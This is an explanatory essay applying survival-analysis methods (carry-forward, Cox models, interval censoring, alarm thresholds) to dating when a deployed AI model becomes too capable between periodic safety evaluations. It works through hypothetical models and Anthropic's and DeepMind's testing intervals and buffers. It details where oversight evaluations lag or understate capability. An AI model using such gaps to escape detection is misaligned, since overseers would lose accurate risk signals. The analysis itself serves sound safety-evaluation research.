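# Does Carrying the Last Evaluation Forward Misdate When a Deployed AI Model Becomes Too Risky?

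## What a hazard model needs and what an evaluation supplies

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a pathogen, mostly before release but sometimes afterwards. Each test, or evaluation, produces a score on a particular date, and people treat that score as current until the next test. A company that says in March that its model is below a danger limit may be relying on a test from November. Statisticians call this last observation carried forward (LOCF), or carry-forward.

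Medical researchers have long had the same habit. A patient might give a blood sample at a clinic twice a year and have a heart attack between visits. Relating the blood value to the heart attack requires the value on the day of the attack, but the latest one on file is four months old. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics concerned with the time until an event happens, has a large literature on the errors this causes and how to correct them. A method that works in a clinic may still fail for a language model. Judging whether it does requires a few exact definitions, which can be introduced with one imagined system.

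### Capability moves while the weights stand still

Suppose a company releases a language model called Heron. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, stay the same after release. The company tests how good Heron is at attacking computer networks, on a scale from 0 to 100. Heron scores 41 on release day, 46 after 120 days and 57 after 240 days.

Let X(t) denote Heron's true capability at time t, meaning what a skilled user can get out of the deployed system with the tools and methods then available. X can rise even while the weights stay fixed, because people put the model inside other software, give it tools and decide how long it may work on a problem, and they get better at all of this.

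Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call such improvements "non-model gains" and sort them by source. Users can let the model use more computation on each problem. They can build a better system around it, with tools, elaborate prompts or several copies working together. They can also combine it with something the developer never had, such as classified data on software flaws. One of the paper's examples is the elaborate software that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code in the autumn of 2025.

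The software around a model is called its harness. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the weights and the scoring fixed and let models edit only their own harnesses. One mid-sized open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, went from solving 23.8% to 38.1% of a set of command-line tasks whose transcripts it had not seen while editing. A harness developed with one model can also improve another. In *StarHarness* (2026), a harness that researchers had developed with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 raised the newer GPT-5.5 from 50.8% to 78.7% on a benchmark of IT operations, with no further adjustment. So Heron's X could jump because of work somebody did on a different model.

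Improving a model after its main training run doesn't take a large company. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed techniques for doing this. Most improved benchmark results by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Any extra training they needed typically used less than 1% of the computation of the original run.

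X can also fall. If the company closes a loophole that let users get around Heron's refusals, a skilled user gets less out of the deployed system than the day before. X also depends on who the skilled user is, since a government laboratory will get more out of Heron than a student. The definition therefore works only if the user's resources stay the same across dates.

Nobody observes X. The company observes a score W, and the usual way to write the relation is

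W = X + error,

with a fresh error at each test. The simplest assumption is classical measurement error: the errors average zero, have a constant spread and do not depend on the true value. Evaluations can break that assumption in several ways, and one of them shows why W and X need separate letters. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, argue that a score from a test with a small computing budget can understate what the same model does with a large one. An error of that sort has a direction, and averaging over more runs will not remove it.

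### Incidents, hazards and the Cox model

The event to model here is the first confirmed case in which an attacker uses Heron to break into a company's network. The hazard h(t) is the rate at which such an event occurs at time t among systems that have not yet had one. It equals the probability of an incident in the next short interval, given none so far, divided by the length of that interval. A hazard of 0.02 per month means that a system with no incident so far has roughly a 2% chance of one in the coming month. If the hazard stays there for a year, the chance of no incident that year is exp(−0.24), or about 79%.

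Researchers already fit hazard models to AI agents, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes, but they measure time in the minutes a human would need for a single task, whereas Heron's clock counts days since release.

In any real collection of AI systems, many will have had no incident by the day the analyst stops counting. The analyst knows only that their time to an incident is longer than the time observed so far, which is called right censoring, or just censoring. Censoring does not bias the analysis as long as the systems still under observation are a fair sample of all those that would have been there without it. *Analysis of time-to-event for observational studies* (Andersen, Pohar Perme and colleagues, 2020), a guide for medical researchers, advises noting why each subject left, because people who drop out deserve more suspicion than people who were still there when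 the study ended. A company might, for example, withdraw an AI model because its staff fear an incident, and the remaining systems would then be safer than the full set would have been.

The standard way to connect a changing quantity to a hazard is the Cox model:

h(t) = h₀(t) exp(γX(t)).

Here h₀(t) is a baseline hazard that all the systems share and may take any shape over time. The association coefficient γ is the change in the log hazard for each additional unit of true capability. If γ is 0.07 per point, ten more points multiply the hazard by exp(0.7), or about two.

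How does anyone estimate γ without knowing the baseline? Therneau, Atkinson and Crowson (2026), in *Using Time-Dependent Covariates in the Cox Model*, describe the procedure as a lottery. At the moment of each incident there is a draw among all the systems then at risk, and each holds tickets in proportion to exp(γX(t)). The chance that system i "wins" the incident is its own tickets divided by everybody's:

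exp(γXᵢ(t)) / Σⱼ exp(γXⱼ(t)).

The baseline appears in every term, so it cancels. If three systems have true capabilities of 60, 50 and 40, and γ is 0.07, their chances of being the one with the incident are about 57%, 28% and 14%. Estimating γ means finding the value that makes the observed incidents, taken together, as probable as possible.

The sum in the denominator requires the value of X for every system at risk at the exact time of each event. Suppose a rival of Heron's has an incident on day 200 of its deployment. The calculation needs the rival's X on that day and Heron's X on day 200 of its own deployment, although Heron had no incident and nobody tested it that day. Cao, Churpek and colleagues (2015) state in *Analysis of the Proportional Hazards Model With Sparse Longitudinal Covariates* that this likelihood cannot be computed from occasional readings, so the missing values have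 to be filled in somehow. Estimating γ also requires records from many systems, not just Heron, because each system has at most one first incident. The gaps in all of those records affect the estimate.

### Carrying the last score forward

Carry-forward fills the gaps with the latest score. If an attacker uses Heron for a break-in on day 310, the analyst's file looks like this:

| Days since release | Score in use | Incident at the end of the interval? |
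|---|---|---|
| 0 to 120 | 41 | No |
| 120 to 240 | 46 | No |
| 240 to 310 | 57 | Yes |

The score in use is a step function, flat between tests with a jump at each test date. On day 200, the score in use for Heron is 46. Its true capability may have risen steadily after the second test, or jumped a week later when somebody published a better harness, but the file would be the same in either case.

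Drawing a straight line between the scores would put Heron at 43.5 on day 60, halfway between 41 and 46, but nobody had the 46 yet on day 60. Therneau and colleagues warn against exactly this kind of interpolation. A covariate in a Cox model may depend on the past in any way, but not on the future. If it does depend on the future, the estimate can be much too high, much too low or nearly right, and it is close to impossible to tell in advance which. Carry-forward follows this rule, and it runs in any standard software, which partly explains its popularity.

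The carried-forward series still has three weaknesses, which correspond to three assumptions of the Cox model that *Including an infrequently measured time-dependent error-prone covariate in survival analyses* (Philipps, Freedman and colleagues, 2025) identifies as rarely true. First, the reading goes out of date. On day 239, the figure in use for Heron is still the one from day 120. Second, the reading contains error, and carry-forward repeats that error every day until the next test. Third, the series stops at the event, so if capability does drive incidents, the systems whose capability rose fastest will tend to have the shortest records.

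The last weakness involves a distinction survival analysts draw between external covariates, which exist whether or not the subject is still under observation, and internal ones, which can be measured only while the subject is there. Air pollution in a city is external because it continues after a resident falls ill, while a patient's blood pressure is internal. Heron's capability is partly external and partly internal. Harnesses keep improving whatever happens to Heron, but after a serious break-in the company may restrict Heron or take it down, and the incident then changes X itself. Statisticians have developed corrections for all three weaknesses, including some that model the trajectory and the hazard together, but a correction that treats X as external when it is partly internal rests on a false assumption.

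### Limits and crossing dates

People mostly want to know when Heron became too risky. Answering that requires a limit, which can be set on either the score or the hazard. A score limit applies to capability. For example, it might rule out release without extra safeguards once the score reaches 50. A hazard limit applies to the rate of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls these capability thresholds and risk thresholds, and gives examples of risk thresholds from older industries. The US aviation regulator holds that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. The paper counts the severity of a harm as part of its risk, but a hazard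 doesn't include severity, so a hazard limit has to account for it through the choice of which events to count.

The crossing date is the first time that true capability, or the hazard computed from it, reaches the limit. For a score limit x\* that is simply the first t at which X(t) ≥ x\*. For a hazard limit h\*, with γ above zero, the Cox model gives the first t at which

X(t) ≥ ln(h\*/h₀(t)) / γ.

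So dating a score crossing requires only X, but dating a hazard crossing also requires γ and the baseline. The baseline is harder to obtain because the Cox procedure cancels it out when estimating γ. Andersen and colleagues complain that researchers often publish their coefficients without it, so readers get hazard ratios but can't calculate absolute risk. The baseline can also change on its own. If the number of attackers doubles, Heron can cross a hazard limit even though its capability hasn't changed.

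Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies base decisions mainly on capability, since tests are more reliable than risk estimates, but use risk thresholds to help set the capability limit. In the notation above, that means choosing h\* and working out the matching x\*. Suppose a system scoring 50 has a hazard of 1% per month and the highest acceptable hazard is 2%. If γ is 0.07, the matching score limit is about 60. If the analyst underestimates γ as 0.035, the limit comes out near 70, and a system whose score is rising reaches it later. (Bias towards zero is called attenuation.) A company that never mentions a hazard can therefore still have an error in γ built into its score limit.

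Still, γ and the crossing date can be wrong separately. Suppose every test of every system understates true capability by the same eight points. The Cox model absorbs the shortfall into the baseline, so γ is unaffected, but every crossing of a score limit that refers to true capability appears too late. Or suppose γ is exactly right but Heron's last test is seven months old. The crossing date is then in doubt because the test is old. A method that corrects γ therefore does not necessarily correct the date, which matters when reading the medical literature, where researchers usually want to estimate the coefficient.

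Davidson and colleagues suggest keeping a "safety buffer" by putting protective measures in place at a capability level below the one thought dangerous. The right width for the buffer depends on how far X can move between tests.

Even perfect tests would not give an exact date. Heron was at 46 on day 120 and at 57 on day 240, so it crossed the limit of 50 at some point in the 120 days between. Survival analysts call such a date interval-censored. Boucquemont, Heinze and colleagues (2014) describe the same problem in *Regression methods for investigating risk factors of chronic kidney disease outcomes*: when a patient's kidney function falls to a set value, doctors know only that it did so between two consecutive measurements. Carry-forward dates the crossing to the end of the interval, the day of the test that found it. *Practical guidance for collecting reproducible time-to-event endpoints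 in retrospective observational oncology studies* treats the same shortcut with scan dates as usually reasonable when the intervals are short and consistent, but as a source of real bias when they are long or differ between groups. It recommends recording both ends of the interval. Using both ends does not break the rule against using the future, because the crossing is being dated after the later test is already in.

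*Regression models for interval censored data using parametric pseudo-observations* notes that methods for interval-censored dates usually assume that the timing of examinations is unrelated to the risk of the event. That assumption fails if a company brings a test forward because its engineers have seen Heron do something alarming. The interval also depends on both scores placing Heron on the correct side of the limit. If Heron's true capability on day 120 was 51 but the test result was five points too low, the crossing happened before the interval began.

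## A worked example: dating one model's crossing from periodic tests

Nobody can check the date of Heron's crossing because its true capability is unknown. Checking a dating rule requires a model whose true capability is known, so this example uses a hypothetical second model, Plover. Its true capability is zero on release day and rises by one point a month. The limit is 10, so Plover crosses it at exactly month 10. The company that runs Plover knows only its test scores. It carries each score forward until the next test and records a crossing when the scores satisfy some rule. All the dates and probabilities for Plover below come from direct calculation on these assumptions.

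### Tests without error

Start with perfect tests every six months. At month 6 Plover scores 6, and the company treats 6 as the current value for the next six months, including the last two, when the true value is already above 10. The next test gives 12, and the crossing goes into the record at month 12. With tests every d months, a crossing at time T enters the record at

⌈T/d⌉ × d,

where the brackets mean rounding up to the next whole number. Ackerman, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement error and bias in real-world oncology endpoints*, use the same formula to simulate cancer patients. If a patient's disease worsens on day 53 and the clinic checks every 28 days, the record shows day 56.

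Plover's two-month delay depends on when the tests fall. Tests at months 4, 10 and 16 would give no delay, and running each a day earlier would give a delay of almost six months. If every position of the schedule is equally likely, the delay is spread evenly between zero and six months. It averages three months, half the interval between tests, so the average recorded date is month 13.

The same half-interval delay appears in cancer trials that measure the time until a tumour grows or the patient dies. Jamoul, Collette and colleagues (2022), in *The case against censoring of progression-free survival in cancer clinical trials*, simulated 10,000 trials in which the true median time in the control group was 12.0 months. With scans every two months, the recorded median was 13.0. The hazard ratio between the two treatments stayed at 0.70 because the delay affected both groups alike. They also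 simulated a six-month shutdown of all scanning. Recording each case at the first scan after reopening gave a control median of up to 14.8 months, depending on when the shutdown came. Treating those patients as lost to follow-up at their last clean scan gave a median of up to 18.0. A company that skips a test and then drops the system from its records would make the same mistake as treating those patients as lost to follow-up.

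Real trials show the pattern too, though less cleanly. *Impact of the timing of tumor assessments on median progression-free survival* (Samaille, Moreau Bachelard and colleagues, 2021) compared patients who received no active cancer drug across 97 trials. Each month's delay in the first planned scan was associated with a recorded median progression-free survival 2.22 months longer. That increase is too large to come from the scan schedule alone, since each extra month between scans should add about half a month, or a full month where most patients have already got worse by the first scan. Doctors may scan slower cancers later, which a comparison between trials can't rule out. Within lung cancers and within digestive cancers, the increase was close to one month per month of delay.

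Dating the crossing to the middle of the interval removes the average delay for Plover if the tests are perfect, although any single date can still be three months off. The choice of date can also change an estimated association. For a study of sedatives and cognitive impairment with about three months between visits, *Data-driven simulations to assess the impact of study imperfections in time-to-event analyses* reports a hazard ratio of 1.47 with midpoint dates and 1.21 with the dates of the visits that found the impairment.

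### Adding error to the scores

Each score now includes an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 3 points (classical measurement error). The company records a crossing the first time a score is 10 or more.

At month 6 Plover's true capability is 6, so a score of 10 requires an error of at least +4, or 1.33 standard deviations. The chance of that is 9.1%. At month 12 the true value is 12, and any error above −2 will do, which has a chance of 74.8%. At month 18 the chance is 99.6%. In symbols, the chance of a score at or above the limit in month t is

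p(t) = Φ((t − 10)/3),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

To enter the record at a given test, the crossing must also have escaped every earlier one. So the chance of a recorded crossing at the k-th test is

p(tₖ) × (1 − p(t₁)) × … × (1 − p(tₖ₋₁)).

The chance that the recorded date is month 6 is 9.1%. For month 12 it is 0.909 × 0.748, or 67.9%. For month 18 it is 0.909 × 0.252 × 0.996, or 22.9%, and less than 0.1% remains for month 24. A release-day test would add a false alarm only about once in 2,300 cases, so this calculation omits it. Weighting each month by its chance gives a mean recorded date of month 12.8. On average, the company records the crossing nearly three months late, but it has a 9% chance of announcing it four months too soon.

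That average stays between 12.8 and 12.9 whichever month the first test falls in, from 1 to 6. The chance of a premature alarm changes more, from 2% with tests at months 4 and 10 to 38% with tests at months 3 and 9, but most of the alarms on the second schedule are only a month early.

Next, suppose the company increases its testing to once a month, with the same error in each test. The mean recorded date is now month 8.5, a month and a half before the true crossing. The chance that the alarm comes before month 10 is 67%.

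| Time between tests | Mean recorded month, perfect tests (all schedule positions) | Mean recorded month, error of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 13.0 | 12.8 |
| Three months | 11.5 | 10.8 |
| Two months | 11.0 | 9.9 |
| One month | 10.5 | 8.5 |

Testing more often shortens the delay caused by relying on an old score, but it also makes an early alarm more likely. The rule stops at the first high score, and each extra test before month 10 is another chance for measurement error to produce one. Monthly testing gives nine such chances. The probability of a falsely high score is only 5% at month 5, 16% at month 7 and 37% at month 9, but across all nine tests an early alarm is more likely than not. A score that is too low has no comparable effect, because the company tests again the next month.

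Which effect is larger depends on the size of the error relative to how much capability grows between tests. With six-monthly tests, Plover gains 6 points between tests, twice the standard deviation of the error, and the recorded date is late on average. With monthly tests, it gains a third of a standard deviation, and the recorded date is early on average. The two effects balance when the standard deviation is about 1.4 times the growth between tests. Testing Plover every two months comes close to this balance and gives a mean date near month 10, but only about a third of the individual dates are right. About a third are early and a third are late, and the average miss is 1.8 months.

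The early bias also depends on the errors being independent from one test to the next. If the company reused the same questions and staff, much of the error might repeat. In the extreme case, where every test of Plover has the same random error, monthly testing gives no early bias. Depending on that error, the recorded crossing could come three months early or three months late, but on average it would be off only by the usual half-interval.

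Doctors face the false-alarm problem when patients measure their own blood pressure. Rose, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *How often should self-monitoring of blood pressure be repeated?*, used data from 582 patients on stable medication to model a person whose true systolic pressure starts at 130, with a treatment limit of 135. After three months, the chance of a reading above the limit is 15.2%, and almost all such readings are false alarms. After twelve months, the chance is 25.6%, and about two thirds of the high readings are real. They conclude that yearly monitoring is probably enough for patients like these. That advice would suit Plover badly, because Plover gains 12 points in a year, whereas the patients' pressure had almost no common trend, so waiting did little harm.

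Ackerman and colleagues found the same change of sign in a different way, by simulating 365 patients with a blood cancer. The true median time until the disease worsened or the patient died was 34.2 months. When the records initially missed half of the cases of worsening, the recorded median was 13 months late. When a fifth of the other patients instead received a false diagnosis of worsening, it was 6.4 months early, though individual simulations ranged from 14 months early to a month late. Irregular visits alone shifted it by only 0.67 months compared with a regular schedule. The sizes of these shifts depend on the error rates that Ackerman and colleagues chose, so only the directions carry over to AI.

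AI developers do get scores this close to a limit. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) discusses Anthropic's trials of how much its Claude models help people with biological-weapons protocols. One model multiplied people's scores by 1.82 and a successor by 1.97, against a limit of 2. Anthropic then judged the next model slightly less helpful. The trials were small and had no confidence intervals, so the rise and the dip may both be noise. If the true value were 1.97 and the measurement error had a standard deviation of just 0.1, a repeat of that trial would have a 38% chance of reaching 2.

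### Waiting for a second high score

The company could require two consecutive scores of 10 or more before raising an alarm. With monthly tests, this cuts the chance of an alarm before month 10 from 67% to 13% and moves the mean alarm to month 11.7. The average error barely changes, from 2.0 months to 2.1, because the rule mostly replaces early alarms with late ones. After an alarm, the company can backdate the crossing to the first of the two scores. The mean recorded date is then month 10.7 and the average error is 1.6 months, but the company still learns of the crossing a month after the recorded date.

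The same rule works very badly with six-monthly tests. It cannot raise a false alarm before month 10, but on average the alarm comes at month 19.1, because confirmation takes another six months and a single score that is low by chance restarts the count.

Averaging several scores is another option, with a similar trade-off. Sturdevant and Lumley (2016), in *Testing for carryover effects after cessation of treatments*, compared ways to diagnose high blood pressure, including one high reading, two in a row and the average of three. They point out that a single reading is too noisy, while an average over a long period makes it impossible to say when the condition began. Plover's company can avoid this problem by averaging tests run on the same day. Four runs at each monthly test would halve the standard deviation to 1.5 points and bring the mean recorded date to month 9.9, with a 34% chance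 of an early alarm, but would require four times as many tests.

A confirmed crossing may also be temporary. *Assessment of Definitions of Sustained Disease Progression in Relapsing-Remitting Multiple Sclerosis* (Healy, Engler and colleagues, 2013) followed 929 patients, most of whom had their disability scored every six months. When the rules required an increase in the overall disability score at two visits in a row, about half of the patients who met them later dropped back. Requiring three visits made little difference. Kidney function can also rebound. In *Intra-individual variability of eGFR trajectories in early diabetic kidney disease*, 73 patients had lost more than 30% of their kidney function by year 3, but only 60% of them still met that definition at year 4 and 45% at year 5. Some of these reversals are measurement error and some are real recovery. Plover never recovers, but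 a deployed model can, and a run of high scores can't show whether the change is permanent.

Global warming shows how both kinds of rule can misdate a crossing. The limit of 1.5 °C applies to a long-term average, while single years vary with the weather. According to Xinhua's *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold* (2026), 2024 was the first calendar year above 1.5 °C and 2026 is virtually certain to be the second, so 2025 was below it. PBS's *Scientists say another hot year is a warning shot* reports that two monitoring groups put the likely crossing of the long-term average at 2029, about five years after the first high year. Waiting for a run of high readings tends to give a date that is too late. In Eos' *We're about to reach the Paris Agreement limit if we haven't already*, the climate scientist Alex Cannon says that in most models the long-term average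 passes the limit before twelve consecutive months do.

### Fitting a trend line

Plover's company might instead draw the best straight line through all its scores and see where the line reaches 10. Here it matters whether the company wants an alarm or a historical date. *Estimating a Random Walk First-Passage Time from Noisy or Delayed Observations* (2012) distinguishes rules that must decide using only the data so far from estimates that can use the whole record.

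The line dates the crossing very well in retrospect. Fitted to monthly scores up to month 18, it puts the crossing at month 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7 months. With three scores, from months 6, 12 and 18, the standard deviation is about 1.9 months. But the company doesn't have either estimate until month 18, eight months after the crossing.

The line is less useful as an alarm. If the company refits it every month and acts once the line's current value reaches 10, the chance of a false reading at month 7 falls from 16% to 7%. At month 9 it is still 29%, so the chance of an early alarm is at least that high. With only two scores, the line passes through both, so its current value is the latest score and fitting it brings no improvement.

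The line also does so well because Plover improves at a constant rate. Suppose a model instead stayed at 4 for nine months and then jumped to 12 at month 10, when somebody published a better harness. An error-free monthly test would catch the jump at once, but a line fitted to all the scores would give a score of 6.8 that month and would not pass 10 until month 12.

When noise is low, the latest score may be enough. *Seeing Below the Limit of Detection* (2026) found that adding past levels and slopes to the latest laboratory values did not improve predictions for 312 patients with liver disease. The added history did help in the paper's simulations of tumour DNA in blood, where readings are much noisier.

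Anterola and colleagues propose a limit on the slope itself. Their rule for AI that speeds up AI research applies when a company's models improve at five times a baseline rate, measured over at least three months. They tried it on Claude Mythos Preview, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The rate was 2.7 times the baseline when measured against a model from 134 days earlier, and 3.3 times when measured against one from 61 days earlier. Both are below five, but the difference shows how much the choice of window can matter. For Plover, a slope computed from two scores three months apart has a standard deviation of 1.4 points a month, which is larger than the true slope of 1 point a month. Doubling the window halves that error but delays the answer.

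### Setting the alarm below the limit

A safety margin offsets the delay. If the company acts at a score of 7 instead of 10, six-monthly tests give an average alarm date of month 10.0, which is when Plover's score reaches 10. The dates match because the average delay is about three months, and Plover gains three points in that time.

| Rule | Time between tests | Mean alarm month | Chance of an alarm before month 10 |
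|---|---|---|---|
| First score of 10 or more | Six months | 12.8 | 9% |
| First score of 10 or more | One month | 8.5 | 67% |
| Two scores in a row of 10 or more | Six months | 19.1 | 0% |
| Two scores in a row of 10 or more | One month | 11.7 | 13% |
| First score of 7 or more | Six months | 10.0 | 37% |
| First score of 7 or more | One month | 5.6 | 98% |

Whether an early alarm is an error depends on its purpose. Someone writing the history of Plover wants a date close to month 10, but someone who has to install safeguards wants an alarm before then. The six-monthly schedule with a three-point margin fails to give that advance alarm 63% of the time, even though its average alarm date is right. To be 95% sure of an alarm at the month-6 test, the company would have to set the alarm level at about 1 point, which Plover reaches a month after release. Monthly tests with the three-point margin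 give a 98% chance of an alarm in time, but on average it comes more than four months early, so the company has safeguards or restrictions in place for months before they are needed.

Engineers who monitor wear in machines have formalized this. In *Optimization of Condition Monitoring Decision Making by the Criterion of Minimum Entropy*, a machine is cleared until the next inspection if a noisy reading falls below a maintenance threshold, which is set at or below the level at which the machine fails. The decision therefore concerns the machine's condition over the whole coming interval, and a company makes the same kind of decision about a model when it carries a score forward. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that Google DeepMind's safety framework refers to a similar gap between threshold and failure, a "safety buffer", but does not give its size.

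### A shortfall in every score

So far the errors have averaged zero. In the next case, every score is two points lower, as might happen if the testers never get as much out of Plover as a skilled user does.

If the shortfall is the only error in the tests, Plover's score reaches 10 at month 12. Six-monthly tests then record the crossing at month 15 on average, monthly tests at month 12.5 and daily tests just after month 12. More frequent testing shortens the wait for the next test, but it cannot bring the average below month 12.

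With random error included again, the shortfall still adds about two months at every testing frequency. The mean date moves from month 12.8 to 14.9 for six-monthly tests and from 8.5 to 10.5 for monthly tests. The monthly mean is now close to the true date, but only because false alarms happen to offset most of the shortfall. If the company averaged four runs at each monthly test to improve precision, the mean would move to month 11.9, further from the true date.

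A trend line has the same weakness. Fitted to monthly scores up to month 18, it would put the crossing at about month 12, with a standard deviation of less than a month. More scores would only narrow the range around the wrong date. The company couldn't detect the missing two points from the scores, because a Plover that started two points lower would produce exactly the same record. It would need a different measurement, such as a test by a more skilled team with better tools.

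## Who sets the test dates: Anthropic's policy and the EU code of practice

The six-month testing interval in the Plover example was arbitrary. Real companies choose their own intervals, mostly in voluntary safety policies, and sometimes change them. Anthropic has left an unusually full public record of such changes. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks.

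### From three months to six

Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that one round finished three days late. Its teams used the extra days to improve elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. The next version, in October 2024, extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the three-month rule had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

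The three-day delay was trivial, but a more serious problem was that some of Anthropic's tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer, or prompting it to reason step by step. Anthropic thought the tests were unlikely to have greatly underestimated the model's abilities, and it now keeps track of such gaps in its testing.

Testing less often means relying on older results, but rushed tests produce scores that are too low. For Plover, doubling the interval from three months to six delayed the average recorded crossing by up to two months, about as much as a score that was two points too low. So the longer interval brings the recorded date forward only if the extra preparation lets the team detect about two months' worth of growth that a rushed team would have missed. That could easily happen if the rushed team had skipped basic techniques,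 but Anthropic gives no figures for either effect when it explains the change.

### What version 2.2 carried forward

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets out the six-month rule in detail. Staff first made a quick comparison between a model and the last one to go through a full assessment. The model needed a full assessment of its own if it was "notably more capable", which meant that at least one of two things had happened:

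- Its results on automated tests in risky domains had improved by as much as a fourfold increase in training computation would improve them. Anthropic calls this a 4× increase in effective compute.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

If neither had happened, no further testing was necessary. That is carry-forward as official policy.

The rule applied to existing models as well as new ones, so it would have required retesting a model like Heron even if its weights had never changed. But Anthropic used six calendar months because it could not measure how much the new methods had added. The interval was therefore the same even if a breakthrough came in the second week. The officer in charge of the policy could order an assessment sooner, but somebody had to notice the breakthrough first.

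Anthropic required testers to forecast informally how far widely available elicitation techniques would improve before the next round of testing, and how the model would then do on the same tasks. Testers also had to leave a safety margin in case somebody fine-tuned or stole the model in the following months and pushed it over a limit. Anthropic concedes in a footnote that these effects are very difficult to estimate.

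The burden of proof also affected the date. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a limit, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. The company therefore starts to act when it can no longer rule out a crossing, which may be long before the crossing itself. This is useful for installing safeguards, but it makes the recorded date a poor guide to when the model became dangerous.

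Ideally, a full assessment would finish within about a month of the trigger. The previous result could therefore stay in force for about seven months, six before the trigger and one while the new tests ran.

### The safety buffer

Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause training whenever its ability to scale up models outran its safety procedures. Serious tests take a long time and can't be run continuously during training, so a model might pass a limit between two tests. To find out in time, Anthropic designed its tests to trigger a warning at a lower level of capability than the one that worried it. It planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute and aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, so that it could safely rely on the last result and keep training while the next tests ran.

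Suppose, for example, that the dangerous level corresponds to 600 units of effective compute and the alarm level to 100. A model at 99 passes its test and can grow to 396 by the next one, which is still below 600. The score goes out of date almost immediately, but the conclusion that the model is below the dangerous level stays true for the whole interval.

This is a sound defence of carry-forward, provided that the buffer is larger than any gain the model can make between tests. With a fourfold interval and a sixfold buffer, a factor of 1.5 remains to cover errors in the tests, growth while they run and improvements from sources other than training. To know where the alarm level lies, the company also has to predict what the model could do with six times the compute.

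In the same review of its first year, Anthropic reported that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. Its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic considered the danger minimal as long as capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but accepted that it might need quantitative predictions later. The October 2024 version of the policy then doubled the time between tests and replaced the sixfold figure, which was meant to make waiting safe, with informal forecasts.

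The assumption of smooth improvement now looks weaker. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. A buffer based on past growth gives the least protection against such a sudden change.

Version 2.2 had a sensible substitute for a fixed buffer. If a model came out just below a limit, the officer in charge could restrict further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready. The permitted growth then depended on how close the model already was to the limit. But the rule covered only training, so it did not address a released model that improves because its users have better tools.

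Google DeepMind started from a similar position. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The early-warning tests were meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the tests ran again. That is the right target for a buffer, because it ties the alarm level to the time between tests. The February 2025 version kept this purpose but replaced the numbers with a promise to test regularly, and more often if progress suggested that the buffer was no longer adequate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the 2025 review that pointed out the missing size of the buffer, also gave the company a low mark for evaluation frequency. An outsider who knew either the size of the buffer or the interval between tests could judge it against how fast the model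 might improve, but without either number, they can't check whether the buffer is large enough.

### How far a released model can move

Both companies expressed their buffers in effective compute, which suits a model still in training. But a released model improves through its tools, its harness and inference compute (the computation it uses while working on a task).

Davidson and colleagues' 2023 survey lets us compare the two kinds of improvement. Most of the techniques it covers were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and Anthropic's trigger for a full assessment was a fourfold increase. By that standard, a single new technique could justify testing a released model again. It would also use up most of a sixfold buffer, and two such techniques would far exceed the buffer if their effects multiplied.

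That is an upper range rather than a forecast. Techniques overlap, so their effects may not multiply, and the score already reflects any technique the testers used. A gain on an ordinary benchmark may be larger or smaller than the gain in a dangerous skill. Only methods that appear after the test and improve the skill in question use up the buffer.

The jumps can still be large. With the weights held fixed, a better harness raised scores by 14 percentage points in work by Zhang and colleagues and by 28 in *StarHarness*. If Heron's score could jump by 28 points, no company could sensibly treat a result of 46 as evidence that Heron would stay below 50 until the next test.

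But neither experiment recorded how often such jumps happen, because both compared a model with and without a better harness and did not follow a released model from month to month. A 28-point jump once in three years would call for a different testing schedule from one every year. The *StarHarness* result also suggests, less worryingly, that some of what looks like change after release is a shortfall in the release-day test. The harness already existed for an older model, so a tester who tried it on the newer one on release day would have found the higher score.

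Inference compute raises the same difficulty. McFadyen and colleagues found that testing a model on a small compute budget can miss what it does with a large one. If a wealthy user could have paid for the larger budget all along, the test underestimated the model's capability from the start. If compute becomes cheaper, a user with the same amount of money can get more out of the model each month, so its true capability rises. Distinguishing these cases requires testing the same model at several budgets on several dates.

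This evidence makes large changes between tests plausible, but it isn't enough to determine how often to test. It does support retesting when something relevant changes, instead of waiting for a set date.

### Risk Reports and the age of a result

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the models it has publicly deployed and some it uses only internally. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) gives the same interval.

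Each report describes the situation on a coverage date, which may be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic introduced this date in July so that its staff could write thorough reports without having to add last-minute changes. It expects the reports to stay applicable for several months.

Anthropic used the whole allowance for the August report. It published the report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The next report is due between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027. By then, the situation described in the August report will be between 122 and 214 days old. The maximum is about seven months, roughly the same as under version 2.2.

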